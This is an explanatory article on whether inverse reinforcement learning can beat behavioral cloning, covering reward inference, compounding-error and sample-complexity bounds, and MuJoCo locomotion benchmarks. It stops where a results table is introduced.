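# Can inverse reinforcement learning exceed its demonstrator and transfer better than behavioral cloning?

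## What do behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning each learn?

Imitation learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it. It suits tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than they can specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane, distance from pedestrians and other factors. Abbeel and Ng both drove competently, but they doubted that they could write down how much weight each factor should get.

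Behavioral cloning (BC) copies the recorded actions of a demonstrator, which can be a person or a program. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a goal from the recordings, expressed as a numerical score, and then searches for behavior that scores well. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert" even when it performs badly.

### A small navigation task

Suppose a delivery robot works in a room of twelve floor squares, in three rows of four. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a charger in the bottom right corner. Puddles cover the two squares in between. The robot's current square is the state, and its actions are moving up, down, left and right. The dynamics are the probabilities of the robot ending up in each square, given its current square and action. To keep the arithmetic simple, every move here succeeds, though on a wet floor the robot might slip one time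 in ten.

The reward scores a single step: −1 for every move, a further −5 for entering a puddle, and +10 for arriving at the charger. An episode ends at the charger or after ten moves, and that maximum length is the horizon, H. The return is the total reward over the episode. Driving straight through the water takes three moves and gives a return of 10 − 3 − 10 = −3. Going around by the middle row takes five moves and gives 10 − 5 = 5. (Many papers set no fixed horizon and instead shrink each later reward by a constant factor slightly below 1.)

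A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The demonstrator follows a policy, and the learner has to find one from the demonstrator's squares and moves, without ever seeing the rewards.

### Copying the actions

BC turns this into ordinary supervised learning. Each recorded step is a labelled example, with the state as the input and the action as the label. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, that is, to maximize

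$$\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

over all recorded pairs of state and action. If the policy is a simple table, the solution is the observed frequency: where the demonstrator went right on eight of ten visits to a square, the clone goes right with probability 0.8. In larger problems a neural network replaces the table. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained their BC baseline in a typical way, fitting a small network to 70% of the recorded pairs and stopping when its error on the other 30% no longer fell.

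This procedure uses neither the reward nor the dynamics. The demonstrator never visits the top row of the room, so the recordings contain no labels for it, and a cloned policy's actions there depend on how the network extrapolates. A slip into that row could cause compounding errors, in which one mistake leads to unfamiliar states and then to further mistakes.

### Inferring the reward

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Most methods for solving it run a loop, which the example of the robot's room illustrates.

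Suppose an engineer supplies three features of an episode: the number of moves, the number of puddle squares entered, and whether the robot reached the charger. The algorithm might first guess a reward of −1 per move, 0 per puddle square and +10 for reaching the charger. The best policy under this reward drives straight through two puddles per episode, while the demonstrator in the recordings enters none. The algorithm therefore adds a penalty of w per puddle square and solves for the best policy again. Once w exceeds 1, the five-move detour earns more than the three-move route through the puddles (10 − 5 > 10 − 3 − 2w), and the learner avoids puddles as the demonstrator does. A w of 1.5 and a w of 50 both fit the recordings. This is an example of reward ambiguity, where many rewards explain the same behavior.

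*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) describes the general structure of IRL as two nested loops. The inner loop is reinforcement learning, which searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return under the current reward. The outer loop adjusts that reward until the resulting behavior resembles the demonstrator's. Together, they produce a reward and a policy. Swamy and colleagues note that economists and cognitive scientists often want the reward itself, whereas machine learning researchers more commonly use IRL to get the policy. This difference in purpose has shaped the algorithms, some of which do little to ensure that the final reward is a good one.

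**Feature matching.** Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm first averages the demonstrator's feature totals over the recordings. It then repeatedly picks the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, and computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls below a tolerance ε. This suffices because a policy whose feature totals are within ε of the demonstrator's also has a return within ε of the demonstrator's under any weights of bounded size, including the true ones. The guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng note that the algorithm may not recover the true reward.

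**Maximum entropy.** Many policies, or mixtures of them, can match the demonstrator's feature totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the distribution over paths that matches those totals and is otherwise as random as possible. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its return. The resulting policy is soft-optimal, meaning that better actions are more likely but not certain. The learning gradient is the demonstrator's feature totals minus the learner's expected totals.

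This model can use the frequency of a demonstrator's mistakes to estimate the reward. Suppose there are only two routes, and the demonstrator takes the detour nine times in ten and drives through the water once. The detour's return is higher by 2w − 2, so the fitted penalty w satisfies e^(2w − 2) = 9, which gives w ≈ 2.1. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. They used one set of weights on features such as road type and turns for all the trips, even though the destinations differed.

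**Adversarial imitation.** Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), doesn't use hand-picked features. It trains a second neural network, the discriminator D, which takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. In each round, the learner runs its current policy in the environment, and GAIL updates D to output higher values on the learner's steps and lower values on the demonstrator's. The learner then treats log D as a cost and changes its policy by a limited amount to lower that cost, which favors steps that D classifies as the demonstrator's. Formally, let A be the average of log D over the learner's steps, and B the average of log(1 − D) over the demonstrator's. Updates to D raise A + B, while updates to the policy lower A + B − λR, where R measures the policy's randomness and λ sets the weight on R.

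Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from a theorem about IRL. A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The theorem shows that if the reward may be any function, with no penalty for complexity, then inferring a reward by maximum entropy IRL and optimizing it under the same preference for randomness returns a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. In that setting, IRL only imitates the demonstrator indirectly and does no better. It can improve on the demonstrator only if some part of the setting changes. Matching the occupancy measure exactly is impractical with a finite set of recordings, so GAIL minimizes a smooth measure of the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures.

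### Is adversarial imitation a form of IRL?

Sources differ on whether GAIL counts as IRL. Ho and Ermon present it as bypassing the intermediate IRL step. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, group adversarial methods with BC as two ways of imitating recorded actions and put IRL in a separate category. But *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) treats adversarial learning and IRL as sharing the same task, and Swamy and colleagues list GAIL as an IRL algorithm. The last view seems more useful for a comparison with BC, because GAIL follows the IRL loop of scoring behavior, optimizing the score, comparing the result with the recordings and revising the score.

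GAIL does not necessarily end with a reusable reward. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that at the game's equilibrium, the discriminator cannot tell learner from demonstrator and outputs 0.5 everywhere. The reward is then the same for every step in every state, about 0.69 per move in the robot's room. A new robot trained from scratch on this reward would do best by avoiding the charger for all ten moves, for a total of 6.9, compared with 3.5 for the detour. Real training rarely reaches the exact equilibrium, so the last discriminator may keep some useful structure, but nothing in the method ensures it. Experiments with GAIL can therefore provide a lot of evidence about imitation in the original environment but rather little about whether inferred rewards transfer to a new one.

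### What each method needs

BC and IRL differ in their inputs as well as in what they learn.

| Method | Needs besides the recordings | Leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | nothing | a policy |
| Feature matching | reward features; a way to compute the best policy for any reward | a set of policies, each with its weights |
| Maximum entropy IRL | reward features; the dynamics (for the taxis, a road map) | reward weights and a soft-optimal policy |
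| GAIL | an environment in which to run trial policies | a policy and the last discriminator |

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list fully known transition probabilities among the inputs of classical IRL. GAIL drops that requirement but pays for it in practice runs. Ho and Ermon report that it needed about as many environment samples as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train their demonstrators from the true reward. The cost can be far worse in principle. Swamy and colleagues prove that on some problems the standard loop needs a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the horizon before its policy gets even roughly close to the demonstrator's return. (Their remedy is to start the learner's practice runs from states in the recordings.)

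However, some IRL methods train offline, from fixed data and with no new interaction, including those in four of the five IRL papers that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review in detail. These methods still have to learn the consequences of actions from the recordings or from a model.

A plain comparison of scores can mislead when IRL has access to the environment and BC does not. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng used a 128-by-128 grid on which 30% of moves failed and went in a random direction. Rewards lay in a few of 64 large blocks. Their IRL algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few recorded trajectories. A "mimic the expert" rule, which repeated the demonstrator's action in any square it had seen and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. But the IRL algorithm could call an exact solver that knew the dynamics, and its features matched the blocks in which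 the rewards lay, while the mimic rule had neither advantage. Abbeel and Ng were open about this, since they were asking only how many times a demonstrator must show a task. The IRL algorithm's better result could come from inferring a reward, from knowing the environment, or from both. Separating these explanations takes an experiment that gives BC the same access or withholds it from IRL.

### Four claims to test

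An early argument for IRL comes from Ng and Russell, who wrote that the field of reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Swamy and colleagues still quote this sentence among the reasons for using IRL. The presupposition is about the task's true reward, while IRL has to work with an inferred one. Each adjective still suggests something testable, and a further claim follows from the fact that IRL optimizes a reward.

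If the reward describes the task more succinctly than the policy does, learning it should take fewer demonstrations. A table policy for the robot has 33 free probabilities, three for each of the eleven squares where it must choose, while the reward has three weights. The advantage is less obvious when the reward is a large network. Ho and Ermon gave their discriminator the same architecture as their policy, so a shorter description does not naturally explain GAIL's results.

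IRL should tolerate flawed demonstrations. In the earlier example, the demonstrator drives through the water one time in ten, and a clone learns to do so equally often. The detour still ranks first under the reward fitted to the same recordings, which has a penalty of 2.1 per puddle.

A robot that maximizes that reward will then take the detour every time, for a true return of 5 against the demonstrator's average of 4.2. This illustrates the claim that IRL can exceed its demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng allow for this by assuming that the demonstrator tries to optimize a reward "without necessarily succeeding". The example favors IRL, though, because a clone that always took its most frequent action would also score 5, and a demonstrator that habitually drove through the water would lead IRL to infer that puddles are harmless.

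The last claim concerns transfer, which means performing well under the true reward in an environment that differs from the recorded one. Arora and Doshi cite Stuart Russell's argument that even a small change, such as noisier dynamics, can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward intact. If the puddles move to the middle row, the cloned robot follows its old detour into the water, whereas a robot that plans afresh with the inferred reward drives straight to the charger. This result also depends heavily on the features. If the engineer had supplied one feature per square instead of one for puddles, the penalty would have stayed on the two squares that are now dry, and the planning robot would have driven into the water as well.

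## Does inverse reinforcement learning need fewer demonstrations in theory?

The usual theoretical case against BC is that its errors compound over long tasks. Supervised learning assumes that the data will be of the same kind in use as in training. A cloned policy breaks this assumption because its actions determine which states it meets next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon.

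### How small errors compound

Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that in the states the demonstrator visits, a clone picks a wrong action with probability ε. In the worst case, a single wrong action takes the clone somewhere it never recovers from, and it earns nothing from then on. A first mistake at step t then costs at most H − t + 1, and its probability is at most ε. Summing over the steps gives a maximum expected loss of

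$$\varepsilon\,[H + (H-1) + \dots + 1] = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2},$$

which is of order H²ε. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, this comes to about 50 of the 100 points available. If the mistakes are independent, the exact loss is somewhat smaller. The clone gets through a whole episode without a mistake with probability 0.99^100, about 37%, and its average loss also works out at about 37 points. A clone that could undo every mistake within one step would lose only about 1 point.

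IRL looks like a natural remedy because the learner runs its own policy in the inner loop. When it drifts into states that are missing from the recordings, the inferred reward scores them poorly, which gives the learner a signal that BC lacks. Another remedy is an algorithm named DAgger, in which the learner acts and the demonstrator then supplies the correct action for each state the learner reached. That can work well, but it requires much more work from the demonstrator than providing a set of recordings.

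### Why the loss need not grow quadratically

The calculation above is right for a given ε. To turn it into a number of demonstrations, we also need to know how small ε becomes after n demonstrations. Let Π be the set of policies that BC chooses from, and R the range of the return. In the standard analysis, ε falls to about ln|Π|/n, which gives a shortfall in return, or regret, of order RH ln|Π|/n. When every step can earn up to one point, R equals H, and the bound grows as H².

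Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that combining the two steps of this argument overstates how many demonstrations BC needs, even though each step is tight by itself. In Ross and Bagnell's three-state example, for instance, a given ε does lead to a performance loss of order H²ε.

The improvement comes from counting episodes instead of steps. Let ρ be the probability that the clone disagrees with a deterministic demonstrator at least once in an episode. The two behave identically until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whichever of them is acting. The clone matches the demonstrator's reward in an episode without a disagreement and falls short by at most R in any other, so its expected shortfall is at most Rρ.

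How quickly do recordings drive ρ down? Suppose the candidate policies are all deterministic and the demonstrator's policy is among them, an assumption called realizability. A candidate that disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ρ of episodes fits all n recordings with probability (1 − ρ)^n, which is at most e^(−ρn). The chance that any candidate this bad fits them all is at most |Π|e^(−ρn). This drops to a small number δ once

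$$\rho = \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

and the horizon no longer appears. In the earlier example, a clone with 1% errors disagrees with the demonstrator in 63% of episodes. It would fit five recordings perfectly less than 1% of the time, so BC would almost certainly have rejected it.

This elimination argument breaks easily, because a small error left over from training can bring the factor H back. Foster and colleagues' main theorem therefore uses the logarithmic loss, which is the objective given in the previous section: make the recorded actions as probable as possible. For a realizable deterministic demonstrator, the shortfall is at most

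$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability 1 − δ, and it degrades gently if training stops a little short of the optimum. With one point available per step, the number of demonstrations now grows linearly with the horizon. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on linear growth for every problem. Their counterexample has only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and it holds even for a learner that knows the dynamics and can question the demonstrator. Hence IRL cannot have a general advantage in how demonstrations scale with the horizon, although it may still have one on problems with helpful structure.

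### Conditions on the result

The linear bound relies on ln|Π| staying fixed as episodes get longer, which it does when the policy uses the same table or network at every step. If BC learns a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to H and the bound becomes quadratic again. Foster and colleagues point out that almost all practical work on imitation shares parameters across steps, which makes the linear case more relevant.

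Randomness in the demonstrator's choices matters more, because the shortfall then shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. In the worst case, a learner needs on the order of H² demonstrations even to choose between two candidate policies. This lower bound applies to every imitation method, including those that interact with the environment, so it is not a reason to prefer IRL. The number of demonstrations needed is again linear in H if no single action can change the expected return by more than a constant amount.

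Realizability is probably the assumption most likely to fail in practice. If even the best candidate errs on a fraction ε of steps, a version of BC that minimizes the number of errors can lose order RHε by Ross and Bagnell's argument, and more data cannot reduce this ε. BC with logarithmic loss still has a guarantee without the factor H, but it depends on a stricter measure of how closely the best candidate resembles the demonstrator over whole episodes.

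Foster and colleagues also ran a check on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and BeamRider, an Atari game. The demonstrators were neural networks that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning. The researchers varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled rewards so that the demonstrator averaged 1 per episode. For a given number of demonstrations, the clone's shortfall stayed about the same on Walker2d as episodes got longer, and it fell slightly on BeamRider, perhaps because longer episodes contain more labelled steps. (On the rescaled return, a constant shortfall corresponds to linear growth in the original points.)

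On two other tasks, however, clones did worse as the task got longer. The decline was slight on a driving game with obstacles and clear when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator's policy becoming harder to represent in longer tasks. They support this by showing that the demonstrator networks' weights grew with task length on both tasks, though only mildly in the driving game. The explanation is plausible, but weight size is only a rough measure of complexity. Each clone also had the same architecture as its demonstrator, which guaranteed that it could represent the demonstrator's policy (realizability), and this isn't guaranteed when the demonstrator is human.

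### What is knowing the dynamics worth?

Since IRL usually has access to the environment, it helps to see what that access is worth before any assumption about the reward comes in. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, studied this for problems with a finite set of states S and a separate choice of action for each state and step. Without access to the environment, a learner that copies the demonstrator wherever it can falls short by at most order |S|H² ln(n)/n. If the learner knows the dynamics and the demonstrator is deterministic, a different algorithm brings the shortfall down to

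$$\min\left\{H\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{n}},\ \frac{|S|H^{3/2}}{n}\right\}.$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, in a task with 1,000 states and 100 steps worth up to one point each, behavioral cloning needs about a million demonstrations to come within 10 points of the demonstrator. A learner that knows the dynamics needs about 100,000. With a looser target of 50 points, the figures are about 200,000 and 4,000, so the ratio rises from 10 to 50.

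These savings are large, but sharing one table across all steps saves even more in the first case. With four actions, ln|Π| is then 1000 × ln 4, and Foster and colleagues' bound gives roughly 14,000 demonstrations for a shortfall of 10 points, again ignoring constants. This requires no knowledge of the dynamics, but it applies only if the demonstrator behaves the same way at every step.

In a follow-up, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved that the factor H^(3/2) is unavoidable in general, even when the learner knows the dynamics. In problems with three states and a reward only at the end, the shortfall drops to order 1/n, with no dependence on the horizon, if the demonstrator is also assumed to be optimal for the true reward. This assumption does not help a learner that doesn't know the dynamics.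 That fits the logic of IRL quite well, since knowing that the demonstrator is optimal for some reward rules out policies only if the learner can work out which policies are optimal. However, the proof covers a very small class of problems.

### Searching rewards instead of policies

Restricting the reward could reduce the number of demonstrations needed by much more. In the earlier task with 1,000 states and 4 actions, a deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so there are 4^1000 policies and ln|Π| = 1000 ln 4, about 1,386. If the reward is a weighted sum of five known features and each weight can take ten values, there are 10^5 possible rewards, and the logarithm of that number is 5 ln 10, about 11.5.

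Planning turns each reward into a policy. If each reward has one best policy, only 100,000 of the 4^1000 policies are best for any of them, and a demonstrator who optimizes one of these rewards must follow one of those policies. Ignoring constants, Foster and colleagues' bound guarantees a shortfall of at most a tenth of R with about 13,900 demonstrations when choosing among all the policies, and with about 115 when choosing among the 100,000. These are worst-case guarantees, so the actual numbers could be much lower for both.

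The saving comes from knowing the five features, which an engineer chose, and the dynamics, which were available for planning. If someone used the same knowledge to compute the 100,000 policies in advance, BC could choose among them and would also need only the 115 demonstrations. Inferring a reward is a practical way to use this knowledge because no one has to list the policies. But it saves few demonstrations unless the class of rewards is small.

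Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm for unknown dynamics. In every round, the learner runs its current policy for one episode, then updates the reward to widen the gap between the demonstrator's recorded return and the returns of its own past episodes. It keeps the dynamics models that fit all the transitions seen so far nearly as well as the best one does, and picks the policy and model with the highest predicted return under the current reward. This optimism leads it to explore parts of the environment it hasn't yet modeled well. The algorithm outputs a policy drawn at random from those of all rounds.

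The number of demonstrations depends on the size of the reward class, while the number of practice episodes depends mainly on how complicated the dynamics may be. With only one candidate reward, the learner needs no demonstrations and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. The number of practice episodes grows as 1/g² in the worst case, where g is the shortfall one is willing to accept. A lower bound by Li and colleagues shows that on some problems, every method also needs at least order σ²/g² demonstrations, however much it practices, where σ² is the variance of the return. Interaction can therefore reduce the factor for the size of the class, but it cannot generally remove the dependence on g.

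### Why random dynamics can favor behavioral cloning

Li and colleagues compare their bounds with those of Foster and colleagues in four cases. In the table below, L_Π is ln|Π| and L_R is the corresponding logarithm for the reward class. The return lies between 0 and 1, and the table omits constants and minor terms.

| Demonstrator | Dynamics | Demonstrations for BC | Demonstrations for Li and colleagues' method |
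|---|---|---|---|
| random | random | σ² L_Π / g² | σ² L_R / g² |
| random | deterministic | σ² L_Π / g² | σ² L_R / g² |
| deterministic | random | L_Π / g | σ² L_R / g² |
| deterministic | deterministic | L_Π / g | L_R / g |

In three of the cases, the comparison depends on which class is smaller. The exception is a deterministic demonstrator in a random environment, where behavioral cloning has the better dependence on g.

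The reason is that the two methods estimate different things. BC has to learn which action the demonstrator takes in each state. If the demonstrator is deterministic, seeing its action in a state once is enough, however randomly the environment behaves afterwards. The adversarial method is trained to match how often the demonstrator visits each state, which it has to estimate from a limited number of random episodes.

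Suppose a robot's first move sends it into the left or right corridor with equal probability, unless it first nudges a door that shifts the odds. The demonstrator never touches the door, and in 100 recordings it ends up in the left corridor 56 times. BC copies the first move and the correct actions in both corridors, so the uneven split doesn't affect it. A learner that matches how often the demonstrator visited each corridor aims for 56% left and may nudge the door to reach it, which could reduce its true reward. The typical error of such a frequency is 0.5/√n, or 5 percentage points at 100 recordings, and halving that error takes 400 recordings.

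How much this matters depends on the sizes of the classes. With the earlier values of 1,386 and 11.5, and a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for a return between 0 and 1, BC's bound is smaller only when g is below about 0.002. For a shortfall of 1%, the small reward class is still the better choice. But if the demonstrator is known to be one of 20 standard controllers, BC needs about 60 demonstrations for a shortfall of 5%, compared with about 1,150 for the adversarial method.

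BC's advantage in this case also depends on which algorithms are compared, since a learner with access to the environment could always ignore that access and run BC. Li and colleagues list an earlier adversarial method, by Xu and colleagues, that reaches order 1/g when the demonstrator is deterministic and the states are few enough to put in a table.

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) shows that order 1/g demonstrations and order 1/g practice episodes are enough, even when the demonstrator acts randomly, which might seem to close the gap. The algorithm adds two penalties to adversarial imitation, one proportional to the square of the reward and one on policies that depart from a fixed reference policy. The squared penalty curves the objective around its optimum, so a reward that is off by 1/√n increases the objective by only about 1/n.

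However, the guarantee applies to the penalized objective with the strength of both penalties held fixed. Zhou and colleagues state that the rate does not directly carry over to the ordinary shortfall in return, because the penalties also bias the solution. By a rough calculation, a reward penalty of strength α can distort the objective by up to αH/2, so keeping this distortion below g requires α to shrink in proportion to g. But the number of demonstrations in their bound grows as 1/(αg) when α is small, so the total is again of order 1/g². On the bounds proved so far, BC therefore keeps its advantage for deterministic demonstrators in random environments.

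### The same fit over different classes

BC and IRL are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study the version of IRL that rewards randomness in action with a weight β, which is the basis of both maximum entropy IRL and GAIL. This version, which they call min-max IRL, looks for the reward r under which the recorded behavior falls least short of the best achievable score. An alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the recorded actions most probable. This is BC restricted to policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the class.

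The link between the two follows from the formula for a soft-optimal policy π_r. In such a policy, β times the log-probability of an action is the value of taking that action minus the value of the state. Adding this up over an episode makes most of the terms cancel, and leaves

$$-\beta\sum_t \ln \pi_r(a_t\mid s_t) \;=\; \Big[J^*(r)-\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;+\; \sum_t \delta_t .$$

The left side is the maximum likelihood loss multiplied by β. The bracket is the min-max loss, which is the best achievable score J* minus the recorded return. Each δ_t is the value of the state the environment produced minus the value expected beforehand, so it measures luck and averages to zero. The two methods therefore pick the same rewards with unlimited data (at the "population level"). They also do so with finite data if the dynamics are deterministic, because every δ_t is then zero.

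The converse also holds, under any dynamics. BC over any class of policies equals min-max IRL over rewards equal to β times the policies' log-probabilities, although such a reward only encodes the policy. So choosing between BC and IRL is largely a matter of choosing a class, and the fitting procedure matters little when both classes describe the demonstrator correctly.

The rates support this reading. For rewards that are linear in d features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the learner's and the demonstrator's distributions over episodes falls as d/n, if the class contains the right reward and the dynamics are deterministic. Foster and colleagues had already obtained order d/n, up to logarithms, for BC with policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features. Earlier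 analyses of IRL had given only 1/√n, with a quadratic dependence on the horizon, so the new result improves IRL's rate only enough to match BC's. IRL is preferable if a low-dimensional reward explains the demonstrator but the policy is hard to write down. If the demonstrator instead follows a simple rule that is not soft-optimal for any available reward, BC is preferable. A driver who always brakes at the same landmark out of habit might be an example.

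When the dynamics are random, the luck terms add noise to the min-max method, and its effective number of dimensions can exceed d. Maximum likelihood over rewards should avoid this extra noise, but its objective is no longer convex, so a search may get stuck at a poor solution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm of this kind is both statistically optimal and computationally practical, even with a small number of states.

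### When the true reward is in the class

The comparison so far assumes that the learner must closely reproduce the demonstrator's behavior. IRL has a further advantage when it only needs to match the demonstrator's return and the reward class contains the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour formalize this in an appendix, extending a guarantee that goes back to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

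Let e_n be the largest error, over all rewards in the class, in estimating the demonstrator's average return from n recordings. The learner chooses the policy whose worst shortfall against the recorded average returns is smallest. The demonstrator's own policy is one of the options, and its worst shortfall is at most e_n, so the learner's is also at most e_n. Replacing the recorded averages with the true ones adds at most another e_n. Under the true reward, the learner therefore falls short of the demonstrator by at most 2e_n, plus a small term if the method also rewards randomness.

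For linear rewards, e_n falls as 1/√n. This is slower than BC's 1/n for deterministic demonstrators, but the bound does not depend on the policy class. The demonstrator can be erratic, suboptimal, or too complicated for any network to represent, because the learner only has to estimate a few averages from the demonstrations and then use its knowledge of the dynamics to find a policy that matches them.

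The difference can be large in continuous control, where states are positions and velocities and a slight deviation may grow at every step. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 theorem by Max Simchowitz and colleagues about offline methods that ignore the dynamics and return smooth policies with the same amount of randomness in every state, as BC typically does. In the worst case, the errors of such methods grow exponentially with the horizon, which is far worse than Ross and Bagnell's H². This is consistent with the bound from Foster and colleagues, which requires that BC can learn the demonstrator's distribution over episodes. IRL avoids the exponential growth as long as the true reward is in its class and the averages can be estimated well. This guarantee doesn't apply if the features miss something that matters to the true reward.

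Some of this robustness is available even without an environment. In *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) use only the demonstrator's recorded states and actions and assume nothing about its policy. They assume instead that the learner knows a class of functions containing the value function of every policy. A value function gives the expected future return of taking an action in a state and then following the policy. Their algorithm alternates between looking for the value function in the class under which the recorded actions most outperform the learner's own actions in the same states, and shifting the learner's policy towards actions with higher values.

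The number of demonstrations grows as d/g² when value functions are linear in d features, and as 1/g⁴ for general classes. Moulin and colleagues' bound for the linear case also grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. By their own comparison, Abbeel and Ng's method needs only the second power, because it is given the dynamics and a linear form for the reward. At γ = 0.99, this difference makes Moulin and colleagues' bound 10,000 times larger. Assuming linear value functions is also demanding, because value functions combine the reward with the dynamics, so even a simple reward may lead to complicated value functions.

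## Does it need fewer demonstrations in experiments?

Most experiments on this question use simulated robots that must walk, run or reach for something. The demonstrator is usually a neural network trained on the task by reinforcement learning, so it performs well and can supply any number of recordings. Researchers train BC and an IRL method on the same recordings, then compare their true returns in the same environment. The IRL method nearly always practices in that environment too, while BC does not.

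### GAIL's locomotion tests

In 2016, Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with BC on nine tasks, six of them in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The table shows the results on those six for the smallest and largest sets of recordings. Scores are rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 100.

| Task | Recordings (fewest, most) | BC, fewest | GAIL, fewest | BC, most | GAIL, most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
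| HalfCheetah | 4, 25 | −4 | 101 | 84 | 108 |
| Hopper | 4, 25 | 1 | 101 | 95 | 100 |
| Walker | 4, 25 | 0 | 73 | 24 | 102 |
| Ant | 4, 25 | 39 | 76 | 77 | 98 |
| Humanoid | 80, 240 | 13 | 107 | 59 | 108 |
| Reacher | 4, 18 | 82 | −61 | 98 | 89 |

With four recordings, GAIL matched the demonstrator on HalfCheetah and Hopper, while BC did about as badly as a random policy. BC nearly caught up on Hopper with 25 recordings, but it was still far behind on Humanoid with 240. But on Reacher, a simple arm task, BC did much better than GAIL with four recordings.

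Single entries in this table can be misleading. The clone's score on Walker fell from 89 with 11 recordings to 24 with 25 recordings, and more data should not make a clone that much worse. Ho and Ermon averaged each locomotion score over 50 episodes, apparently all from one trained policy, so an unlucky training run could explain the drop.

### Thinned recordings

A full locomotion episode lasts about 1,000 steps, but Ho and Ermon kept only roughly one step in twenty, so each of their recordings contained about 50 state-action pairs. Four recordings therefore gave behavioral cloning about 200 labelled examples, a fifth of what one complete episode contains.

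Thinning probably hurts BC much more than GAIL, because BC loses 95% of its labels. GAIL uses the recordings to estimate which states and actions are typical of the demonstrator, and neighboring steps are so similar that one in twenty is still enough for this estimate. GAIL can learn the steps in between by trial and error in the environment. The Reacher result fits this explanation, because Reacher episodes last only about 50 steps and thinning would have removed little or nothing.

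BC was a stronger competitor in later work that did not thin the recordings. In *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019), Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson introduced ValueDICE, a method that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure and can also run offline. Their recordings came from Ho and Ermon's demonstrators. BC usually fell short of the demonstrator's performance with one recording but reached it with ten.

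*Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) attributes ValueDICE's apparent advantage over BC to regularization. ValueDICE had seemed to beat BC from a single complete recording even without practice, which would be evidence for IRL that access to the environment cannot explain. But ValueDICE could still beat the BC baseline with its discount factor set to 0, which makes it ignore the later consequences of actions. BC also nearly matched the demonstrator once the researchers added weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights that reduces overfitting. ValueDICE had included its own regularizer from the start. On thinned recordings, ValueDICE did worse than GAIL.

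*Rethinking ValueDice* attributes BC's success to the benchmarks. MuJoCo locomotion has deterministic dynamics and little variety in its starting states, so an accurate clone stays close to the demonstrated path and rarely meets an unfamiliar state. One complete demonstration can then be enough for BC to do well, and the benchmark can't distinguish good methods from mediocre ones.

The main argument for thinning demonstrations is that it makes the tasks harder. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) followed earlier papers in keeping only every twentieth state-action pair for this reason. But someone who has recorded an episode of 1,000 steps has no reason to delete 950 of them. Thinned tests therefore show how well a method learns from few state-action pairs, but they are weak evidence about how many episodes a demonstrator has to perform.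 Varying the starting states more would be a more realistic way to make the tasks harder.

Adversarial methods can work with very little demonstration data. *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) reports successful imitation on Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d from 100 state-action pairs, the same number as in two of Ho and Ermon's thinned recordings. The paper mainly presents this as an improvement over earlier adversarial methods, so it is less useful for the comparison with BC.

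### Results with 64 demonstrations

Li and colleagues tested a neural network version of the model-based adversarial method from the previous section. They used 64 demonstrations per task and averaged returns over three random seeds. OPT-AIL, in the table below, is an earlier adversarial method that does not learn a model of the dynamics.

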